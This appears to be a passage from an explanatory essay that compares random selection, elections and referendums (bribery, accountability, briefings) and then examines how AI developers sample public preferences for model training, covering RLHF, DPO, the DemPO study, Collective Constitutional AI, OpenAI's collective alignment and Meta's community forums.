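| Mueller, Tollison and Willett | The national legislature | Legislative elections | Perhaps elect a president |
| Amar | One ballot per district | Counting votes to find the winner | Vote in every election |
| López-Guerra | The voters for each election | Universal suffrage | Vote if drawn and trained |
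| Guerrero | Members of single-issue legislatures | An elected general legislature | Serve if drawn |
| Landemore | Representatives | Elected officials | Take part in lawmaking |
| Gastil and Wright | One legislative chamber | Nothing, since it is an addition | Elect the other chamber |

Amar's lottery does not give voters more incentive to pay attention. In a district of 100,000 voters, each ballot has a one in 100,000 chance of being the one drawn, which is the same as its chance of deciding an ordinary two-way election in which every split of the vote is equally likely.

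In López-Guerra's scheme, a lottery before each election excludes all but a random sample of citizens, whom he calls pre-voters. They must then go through a programme about the candidates and the issues before they can vote. He expects the lottery by itself to leave election results unchanged because the sample resembles the electorate, so any improvement has to come from the programme.

According to Greene's (2026) review, Guerrero's 2024 book *Lottocracy* proposes twenty legislatures of 450 members each, covering subjects such as health care and trade. Specialising also saves effort. Guerrero (2021) argues in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* that members could spend more time on each issue and develop expertise, though separate bodies might adopt policies that clash or compete for the same money.

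### Is an equal chance of power enough?

In a full vote of the association, each member has one vote in a thousand. With a random committee of 25, each member has a 2.5% chance of holding one vote in 25, which on average is also a thousandth of the vote. If every split of opinion is equally likely, each member's chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a thousand under either system. If the association is known to be evenly divided, that chance is 2.5% in a full vote but only 0.4% with a random committee, after accounting for the chance of not getting a seat.

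After the draw, 25 people have power and the other 975 have none. Umbers argues in *Against Lottocracy* that lotteries create objectionable inequalities that democracies avoid. López-Guerra considers a version of this objection based on social equality, the idea that citizens should not be one another's superiors or subordinates. On this view, citizens need an equal opportunity to influence decisions, but a lottery gives them only an equal chance of getting that opportunity.

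López-Guerra replies with a thought experiment in which a lottery regularly makes a few people "billionaires for a day", after which they return to their ordinary lives. He argues that nobody would come to see them as a superior class, because the position is brief and anyone might have it next. Voters differ from these billionaires because their choices affect everyone else long after the day is over. He answers that a person who wasn't chosen can still say, "It could have been me", and that the draw gave nobody a stronger claim to power.

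How convincing this is depends on the odds of serving. If the association draws 25 members a year, someone who belongs to it for forty years has a 64% chance of serving at least once. In a country of sixty million adults, twenty legislatures of 450 members would have 9,000 seats. Even if every seat changed hands every year, only about 0.9% of people would serve during sixty years of adult life. Greene reports that Guerrero puts the lifetime chance of serving at roughly 12%. The country would need about thirteen times as many seats to reach that figure, for instance in regional and local bodies.

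Equal odds may not be enough to justify the result to the losers, either. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that it must also have been easy for the result to go the other way. Suppose the association picked its committee with a formula fixed decades ago, whose result nobody had calculated. Every member might reasonably have thought their chances equal, but the formula had already settled the outcome. A physical draw in front of witnesses gives the losers a better reason to accept the result.

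An elected parliament leaves just as many people without a vote on the issues. Elections also don't give everyone the same chance of a seat. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, cite figures from Guerrero's 2014 article showing that nearly half the members of the US Congress were worth over a million dollars, and more than half were lawyers or bankers. Elections do, however, equalise the power to choose the members.

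In a referendum with a 10% turnout, 900 of the association's members have no influence on the result, but they could have voted. If they stayed away because they didn't care, they have little to complain about, whereas a member not drawn in the lottery might have cared a great deal. The two cases are more alike if people stayed away because they were working or looking after children. Someone who thinks equality requires an actual opportunity to vote can consistently accept the referendum and reject the lottery. Someone who only wants the procedure to treat people alike has no reason to object to the lottery, and might well prefer it to a vote that only people with a free evening can attend.

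In a comment on López-Guerra's proposal in Equality by Lot's *Ben Saunders* (2011), Saunders distinguishes schemes that appoint politicians by lot from schemes that combine lotteries with voting. Amar's scheme is the easier kind to defend as equal treatment, because everyone casts a ballot and every ballot has the same chance of winning.

### Who authorised the committee, and who can remove it?

In *Lottocracy Versus Democracy*, Rummens and Geenens (2023) describe an election as an act of authorisation, in which citizens choose who may speak in their name. At the next election, citizens can reward or punish those people. They can't choose the members of a committee drawn by lot, or reward or punish them later, so they have to defer to it. Rummens and Geenens borrow a term from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who calls such an assembly a "shortcut" because it reaches decisions without persuading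 the rest of the public.

The association's members could vote to set up the lottery and keep the power to abolish it. Estlund treats this kind of revocable authorisation as compatible with democracy, and irrevocable authorisation as giving up sovereignty. But the members would have approved only the procedure, not the 25 people it selects, and abolishing the lottery next year wouldn't stop the committee from signing a terrible contract next month. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* criticises both López-Guerra's lottery and legislatures chosen entirely by lot, and warns that not every use of lots is compatible with basic democratic principles.

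Elections authorise representatives less than this comparison suggests. People who voted for a losing candidate did not choose the winner, and voters can't remove a member at the next election if that member isn't standing again. *Lot and Democratic Representation* (Zakaras, 2010) describes elections as blunt instruments, even though the possibility of losing office keeps governments at least minimally responsive.

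Guerrero mainly argues that voters usually know too little to hold representatives to account. Suppose an elected representative votes to give the association's printing contract to a particular firm. A member may not know how she voted, what the alternatives were, or whether the contract is good for the association or for him. Any of these gaps can stop him from punishing a bad decision. Guerrero concludes that representatives will then serve whoever is powerful enough to monitor them, which he calls capture.

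Landa and Pevnick reply that voters don't need to understand the contract. They can wait to see whether the journal arrives on time and the accounts balance, and vote accordingly. Voters who judge only results may even get better policies, because representatives then gain nothing from choosing a popular measure they know will fail. This defense works best when results appear before the next election and clearly come from the decision. It is much weaker for a pension reform whose effects take thirty years to show.

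Referendums lack this kind of accountability because nobody can remove the voters. The minority that loses a referendum never authorised the majority to decide for it, whatever the turnout. Its members did have a vote, though, and could campaign to change other people's minds.

Greene also worries that a lottocracy has no obvious outlet for a mass movement, whereas a vote for a protest party can express anger and change a party's platform. She cites John Stuart Mill's view that a legislature needs a base from which opponents can resist the prevailing opinion. Still, if a movement wins over 600 of the association's thousand members, the next random committee of 25 will probably take its side, without any campaign for seats. But the movement can't choose its most capable people to serve or make them keep a bargain with its opponents.

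### Bribes, jobs and briefings

Suppose 60% of voters support a proposal, and a company would gain €3 million if the proposal failed. A random committee of 25 has 15 supporters on average, so the company needs to bribe three of them and can offer each up to €1 million. In a referendum with a million voters, it would have to bribe 100,001 people with less than €30 each and keep them all quiet.

An elected committee of 25 has just as few votes to buy as one drawn by lot. But Landa and Pevnick think members drawn by lot are freer to sell their votes, because they have no re-election to lose. A trade group with a reputation for giving former members well-paid jobs wouldn't have to make an explicit offer. Landa and Pevnick say it is dangerous to give people votes that are often decisive without holding them accountable, and they cite experimental evidence that people in this position act more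 selfishly. Their objection applies equally to elected members in their final term. It also applies to a small referendum with low turnout. If a hundred people vote and sixty support the proposal, bribing eleven of the supporters to switch sides is enough to defeat it.

Selection by lottery is harder to corrupt than selection by election. Equality by Lot's *A theory of sortition, part 1 of 2* (2013) quotes the political theorist Oliver Dowlen, who thinks the most fundamental reason to use lots is to stop anyone from controlling who gets selected. A company can fund a candidate's campaign but can't buy a place in an honest draw, though it can still try to influence people once they have been selected.

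A secret ballot makes it harder to check whether a bribed member voted as agreed. The company could still promise every member €100,000 if the proposal fails. When opinion on the committee is evenly balanced, a member's vote is decisive about 16% of the time, so switching sides raises their expected payment by about €16,000. Secrecy therefore weakens the temptation but doesn't remove it. Secrecy is also less of a drawback in a random committee than in an elected one, because voters who can't remove a member have less use for that member's voting record.

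Drawing the members late gives the company less time to approach them, but it also gives them less time to study. The association could avoid this by briefing a hundred people and waiting until the last day to draw the 25 who will vote. The company would then have to bribe about four times as many people. But each person would be only a quarter as likely to decide the outcome, and so would have less reason to prepare.

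Landa and Pevnick find a similar conflict in how long members should serve. Members who serve briefly depend on officials for information, and officials who dislike a policy can delay it until those members have gone. Members who serve for longer learn to stand up to officials, but they also get to know lobbyists better. The threat of being prosecuted for corruption afterwards would also put some people off serving. Those who still accepted might be unusually fond of risk or attention, and quotas for age and sex wouldn't correct for that. Compulsory service would, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict freedom too much.

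Whoever writes the briefings may be able to sway the voters without bribing them. The legal scholar Ilya Somin says the designers of López-Guerra's training programme would have "enormous opportunity and incentive to skew it". López-Guerra concedes this, and accepts that universal suffrage may be safer in countries that can't prevent it. He suggests having fifty randomly chosen economics professors score each candidate's economic proposals. Guerrero's version, described in Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, might draw the experts from a database and let former members oversee the hearings. Choosing experts by lottery makes it harder to pick friendly witnesses, but somebody still has to decide who belongs in the database.

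Elected parliaments also rely on officials and lobbyists for information, and parliamentary leaders control the agenda. In a referendum, the best-funded campaign supplies much of the information. Landa and Pevnick expect energy companies to try to shape public opinion on climate change under any of these systems. A committee at least hears its evidence in a known place, and critics can examine its list of witnesses.

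Some critics doubt that briefings can do enough. The philosopher Jason Brennan points out that most students still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester. López-Guerra answers that voters only need to know which policy experts expect to work better, just as parents can decide on a child's brain surgery by consulting several neurologists without becoming neurologists. A paper whose abstract appears in Equality by Lot (2026) objects instead that ordinary citizens have lower cognitive abilities than elected officials. The paper defends only a qualified version of this objection and doesn't present it as a decisive reason against legislatures drawn by lot. Neither objection favors a referendum, because the same citizens would vote in it with less preparation.

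### Leaving the final decision to others

Many of these problems shrink if the committee only advises. Landa and Pevnick support this use of random selection. If a well-briefed panel disagrees with existing policy, voters can ask their representatives to explain the policy, and the disagreement may be a sign that a special interest has captured it. Landa and Pevnick add that it is best if people don't trust such panels completely, because a panel whose advice everyone follows is as worth bribing as a legislature.

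Giving the panel a limited veto is a middle course. Zakaras would let a chamber drawn by lot accept or reject bills from the elected legislature but not change them. Landa and Pevnick object that the legislature could get almost anything through by making each bill one that the chamber slightly prefers to the status quo. Giving the chamber more power would solve this but would also make its members more attractive to lobbyists.

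A panel can also draft a proposal and leave the decision to a referendum, as happened with abortion in Ireland. Everyone then has a vote, and bribing the panel no longer guarantees the result. Most voters will not have studied the question, but they can use the panel's reasons, and they may trust a panel of people like themselves more than a political party. The panel still controls what appears on the ballot, unless others can add alternatives.

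*Republic or Democracy?* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) proposes that parliament and the citizens vote at the same time with equal weight. A change passes if its support in parliament and its support among citizens add up to at least 100%. With 58% support in parliament and 45% among citizens, the total is 103% and the change passes, whereas a system that required both majorities would block it. The model assumes that members of parliament know more than citizens but want somewhat different things. For any single decision whose details are known, either parliament alone or the citizens alone would do at least as well as the combined vote. But the combined vote can do better when a constitution has to fix one rule for many decisions that nobody can foresee.

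A random sample of citizens could cast the citizens' half of the vote, so the others wouldn't have to do the reading. If the sample had 25 members, bribing three of them would move the total by 0.12, which is enough to change a close result. A larger sample would therefore be needed. With 1,001 members, the same shift would take about 120 bribes.

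## Whose preferences should count when the public is asked about AI systems?

When AI developers ask the public how their systems should behave, they are choosing a committee. A chatbot will be used in countless situations and may affect billions of people, but only a few hundred or a few thousand people supply the judgements that shape its answers. So far, developers have mostly asked Americans or residents of a handful of countries, and have kept the final decision for themselves. Sampling theory explains why a small group can be enough, but not which population developers should draw it from.

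### Voting on answers or on principles

One way to use people's judgements is to have them compare individual answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones picked. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The other way is for a group to agree on general principles, such as "answers should be balanced." In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a second model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle.

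Agreeing on principles takes far fewer votes, because one principle covers many situations. But a model then casts all the votes on individual cases, and a vague principle leaves it a lot of discretion. Majorities can also accept each of several principles and still dislike the answer that the principles jointly require, as with the three judges in the breach-of-contract case. Having raters compare answers avoids both problems, but only on the questions they see, which are a tiny fraction of those users will ask.

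### Sampling people and questions together

Every member of the association's committee of 25 votes on every issue, but people who rate an AI system's answers each see only a few questions, and often only one person rates a given pair of answers. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models this by sampling people and issues together. Each label records a random person's view on a random issue, and important issues come up more often. A mechanism then uses these labels to choose a policy that gives a decision on every issue, including those nobody rated. It can choose only from a set of permitted policies, such as those a particular model can learn.

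Suppose a developer asks one random rater per question whether a short or a detailed answer is better, for 1,000 medical questions, and for each question 60% of people prefer the short one. If the model can choose a style separately for each question, a single rater decides each choice, and the model goes against the majority about 400 times. If it has to use the same style throughout, the labels work like the votes of a 1,000-member committee on a single issue, and a committee of that size would almost never choose the style that only 40% of people prefer.

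Treating similar cases alike can also do harm. Suppose 900 of the questions are about colds and 100 are about cancer, and 70% of people want short answers about colds but only 20% want them about cancer. Short answers then get 65% of the labels, so a model with a single style gives short answers about cancer too, which 80% of people don't want. The model must be flexible enough to tell the two kinds of question apart, but each extra distinction leaves fewer labels to base each choice on.

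Qiu measures this flexibility with the VC dimension, a standard quantity in learning theory. It is the largest number of issues for which the permitted policies include every possible combination of decisions.

| What the model can do | Permitted policies | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Use one style for everything | 2 | 1 |
| Use one style for colds and one for cancer | 4 | 2 |
| Choose separately for each of 1,000 questions | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 |

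In the second row, a question about colds and a question about cancer can receive any of the four combinations of styles. Any three questions include at least two of the same kind, which must receive the same style, so the dimension is 2.

For issues with two options, Qiu proves that it is enough to have

$$|S|\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,d\left(\log d+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

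labels, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $c$ is an unspecified constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of labels that agree with a policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the average share of the population that agrees with it, for every permitted policy at once. An ordinary poll needs fewer responses because it measures a policy that someone chose beforehand. Here the labels also determine which policy wins, so a flexible enough model could find one that fits them by accident.

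Majority voting here means choosing the permitted policy that agrees with the most labels. The population's agreement with this policy is at most $2\varepsilon$ lower than with the best permitted policy, because agreement measured from the labels may be $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen policy and $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one. If the best policy matches people's wishes 70% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, the chosen policy matches them at least 68% of the time, so disagreements rise from 30 to at most 32 per hundred, a ratio of about 1.07.

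The sample size required by the formula grows with the complexity of the choice, as it does for panels that divide a budget, but doesn't depend on the number of people or issues. A large language model can learn such a wide range of policies that the formula gives no useful number for it. The proof also assumes that each label comes from a fresh draw of a person and an issue. But in the dataset used below, 1,394 people supplied 57,750 comparisons, or about 41 each, so one person's unusual taste can appear dozens of times.

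### More labels can't settle a choice among three answers

Suppose a user asks for something slightly risky, and the model can answer, answer with a warning, or refuse. The population is split into three equal camps.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer | Warn | Refuse |
| 2 | Warn | Refuse | Answer |
| 3 | Refuse | Answer | Warn |

Two thirds of people prefer answering to warning, two thirds prefer warning to refusing, and two thirds prefer refusing to answering. Each option loses to another by the same margin, and collecting more labels would not produce a winner.

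Qiu proves a general result of this kind for issues with at least three outcomes, when any combination of rankings is permitted. No mechanism based on samples can meet all three of these conditions for every population:

- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the mechanism almost never ranks them the other way round.
- How the mechanism ranks two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two.
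- If people aren't evenly split between two outcomes, the mechanism settles on one ranking of them as the sample grows.

The proof turns the problem into an ordinary election. A population with an odd number of equal camps behaves like a small electorate with one voter per camp, and with enough labels the mechanism acts like a fixed voting rule for that electorate. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, any such rule that meets the first two conditions is a dictatorship. But a mechanism based on random samples can't be a dictatorship, because it treats people as interchangeable.

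Restrictions on the permitted policies can remove the conflict. In one of Qiu's examples, a jury must not punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. The jury can always make the sentence for the $5,000 burglary more lenient without breaking this rule, but it can't always make it harsher. Qiu calls a ranking privileged if a policy can always switch to it, leaving everything else unchanged, and still be permitted. The impossibility appears whenever an issue's privileged rankings form a cycle through three or more outcomes. For any pattern without such cycles, at least one set of permitted policies allows a mechanism to meet all the conditions. It is still an open question whether every such set does.

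A developer can also give up one of the conditions. For example, a mechanism could give each answer points according to its place in people's rankings and choose the policy with the highest total. With enough labels, the chosen policy's score comes close to the highest score the whole population would give any policy. But the required sample may grow with the number of issues, and adding a third answer can change which of the other two ranks higher.

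### What a comparison leaves out

Even with two answers, training does not simply follow the majority. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, a setting called $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If a share $s$ of many labels favors answer A over B, and the model is free to fit them, it follows from the training formula that the odds of A over B change by a factor of

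$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, this has the following effect.

| Share who prefer A | How often the model gives A, $\beta=1$ | How often the model gives A, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |

With $\beta=1$, the model behaves as if a randomly chosen person decided each time, while with $\beta=0.1$ it behaves more like a committee that follows the majority. Where there is only one label, the formula has no limit, so training keeps pushing the model towards that person's choice until the developer stops it.

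The starting model also affects the result. If it starts out a hundred times as likely to give B as A, a 60% majority for A multiplies the odds of A by only about 58 when $\beta=0.1$, and the model still gives B 63% of the time. The starting model works like a default that favors the status quo, except that it can also override clear majorities.

A comparison also leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people would gain 1 unit from a short answer, while the other 100 would gain 40 units from a detailed one. People with weak preferences often choose inconsistently, so the 900 pick the short answer only 56% of the time, while the 100 almost always pick the detailed one. The short answer still wins with 50.4% of the labels, even though the detailed one would produce a total gain of 4,000 units instead of 900.

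The inconsistency helps a little, because without it the short answer would have won 90% of the labels. But people can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so if the 100 gained 400 units each, the labels would look the same even though the short answer would be worse by a factor of 44. Distortion in preference training therefore has no upper limit unless there is a limit to how much more strongly some people feel than others.

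Asking for scores instead of choices may not solve this, because one person's 80 out of 100 may mean the same as another's 60. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) therefore converted scores into comparisons only within the same turn of the same conversation. It counted every difference, however small, as one full preference.

### Training a model on a representative panel

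Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide the use of conflicting human feedback in training. Sana and colleagues cite that paper and take up one part of its programme, who supplies the feedback, but leave open how best to combine it. Their method, DemPO, selects raters the way organisers select members of citizens' assemblies.

Sana and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries talked to language models, scored alternative answers and reported their demographic traits. Of these people, 1,394 had given usable preferences. The researchers set quotas on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match the adult population of the United States. They then used the leximin lottery described earlier to draw a panel of 145, the largest that could meet the quotas with a tolerance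 of 10%.

The lottery can be used in training in two ways. In the hard version, only the 145 panel members count, and each has equal influence however many answers they compared. The soft version uses everyone's comparisons but weights each person by their chance of being drawn. Averaged over all possible draws, the quantity that hard training minimises equals the quantity that soft training minimises, because someone with a 20% chance of a seat, and full influence if drawn, has 20% of full influence on average.

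Sana and colleagues compared both versions with training on all the data unweighted, training on a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States, and no training on preferences. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. To test the results, they had another model, GPT-5.2, write 40 questions for each of 75 principles from an earlier public exercise with about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 also ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, which produced 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the largest model.

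| Whose comparisons | People | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Average number of rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel only (hard) | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted (soft) | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same under all six methods of combining the rankings and for all three model sizes. The advantages of both panel methods grew with model size. In direct comparisons, the hard version beat unweighted training 61.8% of the time and the American subset 57.6% of the time. The soft version beat unweighted training only 52% of the time.

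Representativeness doesn't easily explain the large gap between hard and soft training, because the two have the same objective on average. This panel may have been a lucky draw. Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, and their margins of error come from resampling the rankings, so they don't include how much results would vary from panel to panel.

Another possible explanation is that the dataset's small size helped. Every model received the same number of training steps, so training used each of the panel's comparisons about 20 times and each comparison in the full dataset about twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened the training on the smaller datasets until those models had changed about as much as the others, the models' ranking stayed the same and the gaps between them shrank slightly. However, training still used each panel comparison about 12 times. None of the five conditions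 trained a model on data from 145 people drawn without quotas, which would have been a useful test.

The cleaner comparison is between the soft version and unweighted training, since both use all the data. Here the gain was small, and quotas may not account for all of it. Unlike unweighted training, the soft version also stops people who compared many answers from counting for more than people who compared few.

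The panel was meant to represent Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, while 27 were in the United Kingdom and the rest elsewhere. A British member could fill a seat meant for an American of the same age, religion and education. Sana and colleagues accepted this because a purely American pool would have been too small to fill the quotas, and they acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. The results also depend on one family of models and on a language model acting as judge.

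### Collective Constitutional AI

The 75 principles in this test came from the best-known attempt to let the public write rules for a chatbot. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick the rules. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a survey company recruited a sample meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this requirement, participants were confused and wrote off-topic statements.

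Participants voted on statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per person. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or technically infeasible, which left 275. Even if all the votes had gone to those 275, each would have received about 139 on average, so the effective committee on any one statement had far fewer than 1,000 members.

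Polis found two groups of participants with different patterns of opinion, and Anthropic kept only statements that had enough support in both. This protects the smaller group much better than majority rule. If the groups made up 70% and 30% of participants, a statement with 90% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller would have 72% support overall but could still be excluded. The final list left out both a statement that put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty before collective welfare.

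The rule thus removed the questions where it matters most whose preferences count. A chatbot will still get those questions, and if the principles don't cover them, its answers depend on the model's other training, which the public didn't vote on.

Anthropic's staff then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting principles beside Anthropic's own. About half the ideas overlapped, and the public version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

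To test the effect of the public principles, Anthropic trained two small models, one on those principles and one on its own principles. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and users found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Both models gave answers closer to the views of liberals than of conservatives. The test may have understated the effect of the public principles, because Anthropic used the same training questions for both models, and some of the public principles may not have applied to any of those questions.

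### OpenAI's surveys and Meta's forums

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, derives principles from people's individual answers. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions its pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about as many participants, who lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 questions on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

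OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. Another model ranked the same answers according to the document, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a model looked for changes that would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses, wrote proposals, and had a model check whether participants' explanations supported them.

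OpenAI staff made the final choice. They adopted some changes to the document, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

In Qiu's terms, OpenAI sampled both people and issues, but neither sample was random. Requiring English limited who could take part, and staff chose questions on which people were likely to disagree. Choosing such questions is a sensible way to look for problems, but it means the 80% figure doesn't measure how often the public would agree with the document across everything users ask.

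Meta, the owner of Facebook, has put more emphasis on discussion. It runs its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which works with polling firms to recruit a representative sample in each country. The forums are Deliberative Polls, as described earlier, but participants meet online in groups of eight to ten with an automated moderator. Meta helps with internet access and childcare, which should reduce self-selection.

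The 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Broxmeyer (2024) reports in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that opinions shifted by as much as 20.5% on some questions. After the discussions, most participants thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations and be human-like, as long as users were told.

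According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum's results influenced the company's approach to chatbot memory, its notices about AI, and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral default style. These are changes to products rather than to a model's training. How much the forum caused them is unclear, since Meta chose the topic and may have planned some of the features anyway. Meta also intends to use the results in later decisions, so the 2023 participants could keep influencing the company somewhat as a standing committee would, even though they no longer meet.

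The next forum, in October 2024, brought together 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they favored AI agents that remember earlier conversations and adapt to local culture. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results. But Meta's account of this forum, updated in March 2026, lists findings without naming any specific product changes.

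The same is true of Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which describes a forum Meta held in November 2025 with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Its 503 participants from India and the United States supported using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the user had to approve the final step. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and announces a 2026 forum with more companies. A survey of over a thousand people, described in Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, also informed the discussions.

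The largest exercise was a survey published by Anthropic (2026), which collected opinions without any discussion. It covered 51,993 people in the United States, aged 16 and over, from the online panel of the polling company YouGov. The survey aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and weighted the answers to match the national population, much as soft training weights its raters. Its margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, but it asked about hopes, fears and regulation, not about how a chatbot should answer particular questions. Anthropic announced no change to its models as a result.

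### Users, citizens or everyone?

All these exercises had to define a population before they could represent it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues argue in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that developers should state which public they mean instead of treating their sample as universal. In 2023, Anthropic chose American adults as a reasonable and manageable first step, while recognising that they didn't represent the world.

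Users are the simplest group to ask, since they receive the answers and know the product, but a panel of users would underrepresent the people most worried about AI, some of whom may avoid it for that reason. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were also less inclined to slow its development. The 2023 screening questions could have had a similar effect, since they excluded people who hadn't been following the subject.

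If the population covers several countries, someone has to decide how much each country counts. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so a forum with equal numbers from both would give each American about four times the influence of each Indian. In the invented example below, the first country has 100 million people, 80% of whom want a chatbot to express opinions on politics. The second has 300 million, 30% of whom do.

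| How the default is chosen | Does the chatbot express opinions? | People who disagree with their default |
|---|---|---|
| One default, every person counts equally | No | 170 million |
| One default, every country counts equally | Yes | 230 million |
| A separate default for each country | Yes in the first, no in the second | 110 million |

Separate defaults give the best result here, and letting each user choose would leave nobody dissatisfied. OpenAI doubts that a single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone and is considering several defaults that reflect different values. Participants in Meta's last two forums also preferred agents that adapt to local culture.

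This works when an answer affects only the person who receives it. If a chatbot helps someone run a campaign of mass persuasion, the people it targets have a stake too, and they may live in another country. OpenAI's reviewers considered such risks because its participants had judged each answer separately and couldn't see the effects of millions of similar ones. A panel on such questions should include the people who might be harmed, whether or not they use the product.

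Some critics object to companies making these choices at all. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Anthropic was replacing the constitution for its model Claude with one that put less emphasis on simple rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* criticises the new constitution for placing Anthropic above everyone else whose instructions Claude follows. It also argues that such a thorough document makes questions look settled that should stay open to public debate, and that some of these questions, such as the use of AI to choose bombing targets, should be decided by legislatures and treaties.

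Most Americans seem to share the distrust of companies. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of people trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. But only 20% trusted the federal government to do so, and 20% trusted international bodies. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%.

Landemore, who proposes replacing elected officials with randomly selected ones, also wants ordinary people to deliberate about AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI developers and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast the most powerful systems should advance, which affects people whether or not they ever use a chatbot.

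An assembly of 1,000 people drawn with equal chances from the whole world would have about 180 members from India and 40 from the United States. A country of five million would have less than one on average. If everyone invited agreed to serve, the assembly's decisions on yes-or-no questions would still leave, on average, at most about 1% more people on the losing side than a vote by all of humanity would. Without government backing, the assembly would depend on AI companies choosing to follow its decisions.
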